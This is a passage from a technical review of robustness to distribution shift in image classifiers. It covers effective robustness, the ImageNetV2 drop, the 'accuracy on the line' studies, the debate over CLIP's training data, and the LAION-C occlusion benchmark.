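In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. If we invent a baseline in which *m* is 1 and *c* is −0.69, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%, so the first model's effective robustness is +8.3 points. An accuracy of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, so the second model's effective robustness is −5.8 points.

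A shrinking gap is poor evidence of robustness, because the same baseline predicts a smaller gap at higher standard accuracy even for models with an effective robustness of zero. The predicted gap is 13.3 points for a model with 80% standard accuracy, 8.2 points at 90% and 4.5 points at 95%.

Effective robustness can mislead in the other direction, because a method may raise it while making the model worse at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

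*τ*(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*),

where *f*′ is the model *f* after someone has applied a robustness method to it. If a method turned the 90%/76% model into the 80%/75% one, effective robustness would rise by 14 points, but *τ* would be −1 point. Anyone using the model on shifted images would be slightly worse off.

One robustness test counts a network as correct only if it classifies a video frame and all of its near neighbours correctly. On this test, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

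### The ImageNetV2 gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested classifiers on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs meant to involve no distribution shift. To repeat the original procedure, they searched the same photo site for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals and gave online workers the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, whereas a perfect copy would have changed it by at most about one point. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models, the first of which predates the success of neural networks on ImageNet.

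| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The models kept almost exactly the same order. Recht and colleagues summarised the relation, in plain percentages, as

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet brings 1.11 points on ImageNetV2, which narrows the gap between the two by 0.11 points. At that rate, closing PNASNet's gap would take another 97 points on ImageNet, but its accuracy there can rise by only 17 points before it reaches 100%.

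The newest models gained slightly more on fresh images than the older ones did. They should have gained least if, as Recht and colleagues had suspected, a decade of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the original scores. The new photographs are apparently just a little harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidates for the new set, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

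The true size of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was assembled and estimated that only 3.6 percentage points of the drop remain after correcting for them. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original test set, which suggests that classifiers could too.

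The choice of measure also affects whether newer models look more robust. The gap between accuracy on the standard test and on the new photographs is 1.8 points smaller for PNASNet than for AlexNet. But the new photographs multiply AlexNet's error rate by 1.29 and PNASNet's by 1.63, so the more accurate model has the larger relative increase in errors. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the name "effective robustness" for another quantity, shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. This ratio rises from 0.78 for AlexNet to 0.87 for PNASNet, although both models lie close to the fitted line and so have almost no effective robustness in the original sense. The paper notes that the two definitions can disagree when models differ in standard accuracy. Scores published under the same name are therefore not always comparable.

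### A comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 models and 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, frames from two video collections, and ObjectNet. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and against varied backgrounds, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. They fitted the baseline to 78 ordinary models. It explained nearly all of the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet, and 95% and 83% on the two sets of video frames. Taori and colleagues attribute the looser fit on the last set mainly to categories that match ImageNet's poorly.

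Most robustness methods left models on or near the line. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and their advantage was small. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for one trained with 300 million pictures from a Google collection. This last network reduced the gap from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same Google collection scored −0.2, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

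Two further experiments support that conclusion. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and separately reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125. Both changes moved standard and shifted accuracy together along the line and left effective robustness unchanged. More images of the same kind therefore improve a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. The larger datasets that did improve robustness may have done so because of their variety, but these experiments could not test that because every training set was a sample of ImageNet.

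ImageNet-A is the only natural test in the comparison where a single line does not describe how accuracy rises with ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This bend is largely an artefact of selection, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines on either side of the bend. A single line would have made many strong models appear more robust because of how the photographs were selected, so *ρ* is reliable only if its baseline is.

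### How widely the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern outside ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and compared standard with shifted accuracy on a scale almost identical to the logit. The next table lists some of the results. *R*² is the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small pictures in ten classes.

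| Training images | Shifted test images | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a new test set made by the same procedure | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 |
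| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Where the fit was close, few of the changes Miller and colleagues made to training affected it. Training for longer, changing the settings and using between 1% and 80% of the full training set all moved models along the same line.

The link between standard accuracy and robustness was weakest on Camelyon17, a set of tissue samples used to test breast cancer detection. The shifted test uses samples from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stain and scan the tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals scored between 50%, the level expected from guessing, and 95% on samples from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

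Pretraining on ImageNet had no consistent effect on the pattern. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, it improved accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests, but the models stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained models fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet trains a network to handle many camera angles, which helps with a newly placed wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

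A network trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet includes all ten of its classes. When such networks were tested, their accuracies on the original and new test sets also fell along a line, with a smaller but still present gap between the two sets. Part of the usual drop in accuracy on the new set therefore seems to occur because networks adjust to the particular pictures they trained on, and the rest because the new pictures are harder for current methods.

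### A mathematical model of the line

General theory does not require models' accuracies on the two sets of images to fall on a line. Older results only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, given how different the sets are, and a model could fall anywhere within those limits. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theoretical model in which a line does appear.

In this model, each image is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The numbers follow a bell curve with spread *σ*, centred on a vector **μ** for one class and on −**μ** for the other. The classifier has a vector of weights **θ** and decides by the sign of the weighted sum **θ**·**x**. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy satisfies

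Φ⁻¹(acc₁) = **θ**·**μ** / (*σ*|**θ**|).

The shift replaces the centre **μ** with *a***μ** + *b***Δ**, where **Δ** is a random direction of length 1, and replaces the spread *σ* with *gσ*. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (*a*/*g*) × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (*b*/*gσ*) × **θ**·**Δ**/|**θ**|.

The first term is a straight line with slope *a*/*g*, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In *d* dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any fixed one by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.003 when *d* is 100,000, so this term is usually close to zero. With the simulation's values of *a* = 0.7 and *g* = 1, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy scores about 81.5% after the shift and one with 99% scores about 94.8%, however they were trained.

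The derivation also implies that the line should fail if someone chose the shift with knowledge of the classifiers, because **Δ** is then no longer random relative to their weights. ImageNet-A resembles this case, since its photographs were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. The line should also fail if the pretraining data contain information about the shift, which may explain why the pretrained networks differ from the others on the wildlife photographs.

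A change in how the numbers vary together can also break the line. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same amount in all of them, so the damage depends on which directions a classifier uses. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 with the same pattern of variation as the images themselves, *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good support for one part of the explanation. But the theoretical model has only two classes and linear classifiers, and it does not explain why fog gives a line and ordinary noise does not. It only describes the difference after the fact.

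### The dispute between Taori and Hendrycks

Taori and colleagues circulated an early version of their study in late 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote *The Many Faces of Robustness* partly in response, and Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests. Both groups measured some of the same networks on the same pictures, so readers can check where their results conflict.

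Researchers seem to disagree most about whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues correlated models' effective robustness on the two kinds of shift. For simulated corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation was 0.24 with ImageNetV2 and about zero with ObjectNet, but 0.5 to 0.6 with shifts between video frames. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1% accuracy on such images, while an ordinary network lost 12%. Across neighbouring video frames, however, the first network lost 18% and the ordinary one 19%.

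Hendrycks and colleagues replied that two synthetic methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, improve accuracy on the natural pictures in ImageNet-R and on real blur. The two groups' measurements on ImageNet-R agree. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using both methods lowered ResNet-50's error rate by 10.7 points, and Taori and colleagues calculated an effective robustness of 10.2 points. Taori and colleagues also found that the combination gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and Hendrycks and colleagues report nothing that contradicts this.

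The remaining disagreement is about how general a conclusion the results support. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the hypothesis that robustness methods *cannot* help with natural shifts, which one clear exception is enough to refute. Taori and colleagues, in the final version of their paper, claim only that current methods give "little to no improvement" on the natural shifts then available, and name ImageNet-R as a partial exception. They also averaged over many corruptions and left open the possibility that a particular corruption predicts a particular natural shift. The real-blur experiment is consistent with that possibility, since it compared synthetic blur with real blur.

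ResNet-152 and the pretrained ResNet-50 made fewer errors on blurry photographs than the ordinary ResNet-50, but they are also better on sharp ones, so their lower error on blur is not enough to show effective robustness. DeepAugment with AugMix did improve effective robustness, since it lowered the error on real blur by 7 points while slightly raising the error on clean photographs.

Whether larger models are more robust depends on the definition of robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that size improves robustness on ImageNet-R, because ResNet-152's error rate there is 5.2 percentage points lower than ResNet-50's. Taori and colleagues count only the gain beyond what a model's higher standard accuracy predicts. ResNet-152's standard accuracy on the same classes is 1.1 points higher, and a baseline with a slope of 1.35 on the logit scale would predict the whole gain on ImageNet-R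 from that difference. This is because standard accuracy was already above 90%, where each point is a larger step on the logit scale than it is near 50%.

The two papers' results on training data are more alike than their conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on the full ImageNet collection hardly helped on ImageNet-R, and Taori and colleagues found close to zero or negative effective robustness for several networks pretrained on that collection or on 100 million photographs from the web. Pretraining on Instagram pictures gave very large gains in both studies, but the papers treat these gains differently because they disagree about what counts as a distribution shift. Hendrycks and colleagues set the gains aside because Instagram also contains renditions. Taori and colleagues noted the same caveat but kept the gains as a measure of what a large uncurated collection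 provides.

Two results on adversarial training appear to conflict because they come from different networks. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an error rate on ImageNet-R 4.7 points higher than the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues found a relative robustness of +5.7 points for an adversarially trained network that also had a component for removing noise from its feature maps.

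On clothing, the results of Hendrycks and colleagues support their opponents. Across the nine networks tested on DeepFashion Remixed, the unshifted score and the average score over the eight shifts have a correlation of 0.94, calculated from the published figures. Each additional point in the unshifted score goes with about 0.8 points under the shifts, so the gap between the two scores does not shrink. However, the nine networks' unshifted scores span less than four points, so these data are weak evidence of what a much better network would do.

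### Occlusion on the same scale

On IRUO, the occlusion test by Kassaw and colleagues, models that are more accurate on unoccluded objects are generally more accurate on occluded ones too. But the gap between the two accuracies hardly shrinks in better models, because even Swin loses nearly as much accuracy under heavy occlusion as the weaker networks do.

Kassaw and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, but their scores allow a rough estimate. On the logit scale, a line through VGG-16 (75.5% without occlusion, 43.0% under heavy occlusion) and Swin (89.4% and 59.7%) predicts heavy-occlusion scores of 46.6% for ResNet-50 and 47.3% for ViT-B. They scored 46.8% and 47.7%. The two convolutional networks and two transformers lie on practically the same line, and none has a measurable advantage specific to occlusion. The comparison includes only four models, two of which define the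 line, but the fit is as close as any in the larger studies.

The volunteers saw a smaller set of images, on which they can be compared with the networks. On those images, a line through the scores of VGG-16 and Swin predicts that an observer who scores 94.7% on unoccluded objects will score 78.6% on occluded ones. People scored 80.0%, and the difference of 1.4 points is within the sampling error. On these photographs, people's advantage over most networks under occlusion is about what their better recognition of unoccluded objects predicts. In the vehicle experiment by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, occlusion accounted for most of VGG-16's deficit. That network had trained on only five kinds of vehicle, which may have made unoccluded vehicles easy to recognize without teaching it much about them.

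Effective robustness is a better measure for occlusion than the plain gap because it compares a model with a baseline of other models, without requiring the assumption that the model could have avoided the whole loss of accuracy. For the same reason, an effective robustness of zero does not show that the loss was unavoidable.

### Cases where better models do worse

The line implies that choosing the model with the highest standard accuracy is a safe way to get the best shifted accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which this picks the wrong model. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

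Teney and colleagues returned to the Camelyon17 tissue samples with ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They froze each network except for its last layer, which they retrained for between one and ten passes through the training data. In nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The changes in standard accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another, which produced a much wider range of accuracies. As standard accuracy increased across these layers, accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell.

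Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed the decline. When they kept only the layers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band with no visible trend. Comparing many designs, each at the end of its training, does not show what happens within one network during training. They found some degree of inverse relation in four of five other datasets.

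Their explanation is that a cue can be reliable in one set of images and misleading in another. If a class usually appears against one background in training and a different one in the shifted test, a network that relies more on the background will be more accurate on the standard test and less accurate on the shifted one. Occluders could also be such a cue. A network might learn that a hand in front of an object suggests a musical instrument, which helps only while hands keep appearing in front of instruments.

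Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured handwritten digits in which the colour usually matched the label during training, but less often in the test. Some of the training labels were wrong. Among networks trained until they reproduced even the wrong labels, higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. With correct labels, or when training stopped early, the usual positive linear trend returned. The paper also reports the reversal for satellite images from the collection on which Miller and colleagues had found an almost perfect linear trend. A trend found under one way of training therefore need not hold under another.

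Across 49 designs, Tang and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust in almost every family. For some lightweight designs, however, neither greater size nor extra data made them more robust.

### Household objects around the world

Tests on photographs from different countries give a clear example of accuracy on shifted data rising while the gap widens. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on photographs that households took of their own belongings. The photographs came from DollarStreet, which has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE, which has 61,000 from six regions.

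For each additional point of ImageNet accuracy, models gained on average 1.50 points on ImageNet-R, 1.46 on ObjectNet and 1.18 on ImageNetV2, but only 0.53 on DollarStreet. The line for DollarStreet fits well (*R*² = 0.93), so ImageNet accuracy predicts progress there, although that progress is slow. The steeper slopes for the other three datasets may partly reflect training data, because many of the most accurate models in the comparison had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

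Accuracy on European homes rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on African homes. Richards and colleagues report that the difference between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. That increase depends heavily on the choice of the weakest models as the starting point, since a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large regional difference. The difference already averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 for the best model. On GeoDE, the corresponding figures were 5.0 and 6.5, and better scores on the standard tests did not predict a smaller difference.

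In early experiments, a targeted change did more to narrow the regional difference than general progress did. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on more representative pictures, the difference fell by over two thirds on both collections.

### Whether the tests themselves produce the line

Some recent critics argue that the linear relation between standard and shifted accuracy reflects the choice of test images as much as the models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, consider tests meant to reveal whether a model relies on unstable cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows photographed on pasture and camels photographed on sand. A network can label such pictures by their background and score very well.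 To expose this, the test must include cows on sand, where the networks that rely most on the background will do worst. A strong positive correlation between standard and shifted accuracy therefore suggests that the background still matches the animal in most of the test images.

Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift in most of the leading tests meant to detect reliance on misleading cues, and concluded that these tests are unsuitable for that purpose. The argument does not affect the measurements by Recht or Taori and their colleagues, who did not build their comparisons to detect one particular misleading cue. But it undermines the inference that misleading cues are harmless because models with higher standard accuracy also do better under shift.

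Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on most of the test images falls. Suppose that, from one model to a better one, accuracy falls from 70% to 65% on 60 of 100 images and rises from 50% to 80% on the other 40. Overall accuracy then rises from 62% to 71%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to find groups of related images on which models with higher standard accuracy tend to be less accurate under distribution shift. They found such groups in widely used tests, sometimes covering more than half of the test set. A search through thousands of images will find some of these groups by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a coherent group that covers half of a test. MIT LIDS's *why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports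 that some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, even though their average performance there was high.

Partly hidden objects are easy to overlook in standard tests because so few images in ImageNet's validation set are marked as having an object or person blocking the view.

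## Models trained on web images and tests they may already have seen

Nearly all the networks on the common line relating standard accuracy to shifted accuracy were trained on ImageNet or a similar collection. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on captioned web images and published in 2021, scored far above that line on many natural shifts. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture, or its training images may have been so varied that the 
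test pictures were no longer unfamiliar. Later experiments partly support both explanations, and the balance between them depends on the test.

### A shift for one model and not for another

Test images are "out of distribution" if they differ systematically from the images a model trained on, so the same test set can be out of distribution for one model and not for another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched two training sets for near duplicates of test images, meaning copies that differ by at most a small shift or crop. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%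 of them. It contains near duplicates of more of ImageNet's validation photographs than LAION-400M does, 2.67% compared with 0.14%.

This complicates the use of effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under distribution shift with the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. The ImageNet validation set resembles the images ResNet-50 was trained on, but it may be no closer to a web-trained model's training images than the drawings are. In that case, a small gap between the model's scores on the two sets is weak evidence that it can recognize unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

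### CLIP's training and early results

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. At each training step, the model receives 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) between every image *i* and every text *j*. The error for image *i* is

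−ln [exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/*τ*)],

where the sum runs over all texts in the batch and *τ* is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The error is small when the image is much more similar to its own text than to the other 32,767. The same formula, applied from each text to all the images, supplies the other half of the training error.

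CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picking the class whose sentence is most similar. The best CLIP model matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

A smaller version, CLIP ViT-B/32, scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2, a new test set made to replicate the original. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier models predicts 50.2% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP beat the prediction by about 6 points. The best networks in the comparison by Taori and colleagues beat their predicted scores by about 2 points. On ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and toys, this CLIP model scored 69.2% and ResNet-50 scored 36.1%, although ResNet-50 scores almost 13 points higher on ImageNet. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes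 a larger CLIP as the first vision-language model with robustness comparable to that of people across many ImageNet shifts, with some loss of standard accuracy.

### Captions or images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the sentences used at test time, and the loss function that trains the model to match images with texts. Taori and colleagues' experiments with random subsets of ImageNet had already made the number of images an unlikely cause.

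To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained a CLIP-style network on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their class labels. Both models showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and both were much less robust than CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the network trained with captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from captions in much larger collections.

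Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied set of web photographs and removing most of the language. They started from a network trained on nearly 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, which had learned to match differently altered copies of the same photograph. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million of these photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

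The other two candidates also failed to explain CLIP's advantage. Some of the more than a hundred wordings tried for the test sentences raised effective robustness, but only by lowering standard accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet to reduce a similar matching error, but without text, showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images explain almost all of CLIP's advantage. Captions help indirectly by letting researchers train on a very varied collection of images without labelling it.

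A later comparison suggests that captions matter somewhat more. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs and artwork. Both kinds of model became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP consistently did better, which they attribute to its richer captions.

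### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP's robustness may come from its training images, either because they are varied or because they include pictures like those in the tests. Outright copies of test images matter little. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images from 35 test collections and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points, and the largest increase they detected was 0.6 points. They could not check how many copies their search had missed among the 400 million training images.

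The 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further and removed images that merely resembled the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, as measured by CLIP's features, and deleted every web image that was even more similar. The remaining collection was therefore no closer to the test than ImageNet's training set is. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on each reduced collection. The full collection had about 200 million images, including ImageNet's training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

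| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Similar to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same standard accuracy as CLIP, should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8% when its training data contained no close matches to the sketches, so those matches explain only about 5 points of its original 36-point advantage.

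That procedure removed pictures that closely matched a test image but left millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that renditions such as drawings and paintings still made up at least 6.4% of the most heavily reduced collection. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and kept only the 57 million images that were very likely photographs. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests and stray renditions from the photograph tests. The next table compares CLIP models trained on three collections of equal size by their average accuracy (%) over several tests.

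| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The proportion lost was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on general web images. Drawings in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's success with drawings, but not its smaller drop on new photographs. That smaller drop more likely comes from the variety of the web photographs, though the experiment did not test this by removing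 unusual viewpoints or backgrounds.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues present their 2024 result as a direct challenge to their 2023 one, but both can be true if a model can learn to recognise drawings of dogs from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs. Kempf and colleagues tested this with smaller collections of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images. They trained every model on photographs of all the classes and tested it on sketches from a fixed group of classes.

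| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Four other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The four styles and sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1 |
| The four styles and sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9 |
| The four styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Variety of style alone accounted for 10.6 of the 24.8 points gained between the first row and the last. Training on sketches of other objects can also help, but it lowered accuracy slightly when those objects were among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. The failure was even clearer with quick doodles, where one model scored 50.7% on classes for which it had training doodles and 1.7%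 on the rest.

Radford and colleagues had already found that CLIP scored 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, worse than a very simple classifier that uses raw pixel values. They searched CLIP's web training data and found almost no similar images. They warned that CLIP avoids the problem of unfamiliar images by training on so many that few remain unfamiliar.

None of these experiments removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Web collections surely contain many animals behind fences and people behind tables, so a web-trained model's score on real occlusion may largely reflect training on similar images. Such a model can also be tested with artificial occluders, which it is less likely to have seen.

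### LAION-C

LAION-C, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, applies six artificial distortions to photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour. Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels. Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short coloured strokes, and Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid. The other two cover the object. Geometric Shapes lays 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars over the picture, and Stickers pastes in 100 to 1,200 squares, each 16 pixels wide, cut from other ImageNet photographs.

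Each distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues set the highest at a level where either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, with 273 photographs each. Across all distortions and intensities, there are 131,040 test images.

The LAION-C paper presents evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. A search of LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily found similar images. Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. This performance gap is weak evidence by itself, since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information.

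The third kind is a measurement, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It summarises each collection by the mean *m* and covariance *C* of its images' feature vectors, and computes

|*m*₁ − *m*₂|² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero if the two means and covariances are identical. From LAION's images, it was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to LAION-C. The features came from a CLIP model, so the result depends on which differences that model registers. A distance between whole collections also cannot exclude a few million collages and sticker-covered pictures somewhere on the web. LAION-C is probably less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, but nobody has shown that it is entirely new to them.

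Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 responses in a darkened laboratory. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and participants then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants could earn bonuses for high accuracy. Each person classified 600 images, 300 for each of two distortions, so only about six people saw any one distortion.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. Guessing would score about 6%. The best person's overall score combines the highest score any participant got on each distortion.

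| Observer | All six distortions | Geometric Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| ViT-H, trained as a CLIP model | 57.3 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7 | 11.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

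EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, beat the best person by 41 points on Geometric Shapes and by 18 on Stickers. With 300 images, a person's score has a standard error of about three points, so chance cannot explain either gap. The best person beat every model in the table on two other distortions, slightly on Glitched and by about four points on Mosaic.

Li and colleagues suggest that masked-image pretraining may explain the results on covered objects. The two EVA models and BEiT-v2 were all trained this way. BEiT-v2 learned only from ImageNet's collections, but did far better on Stickers than ViT-H, which was first trained on two billion web images. However, BEiT-v2 scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, so masked-image pretraining cannot fully explain the results.

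### Information left in the covered pictures

To test whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the images, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H model on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 89.8% on Geometric Shapes and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. On clear photographs, it fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The covered pictures therefore contained much more usable information than either the original model or the people had used.

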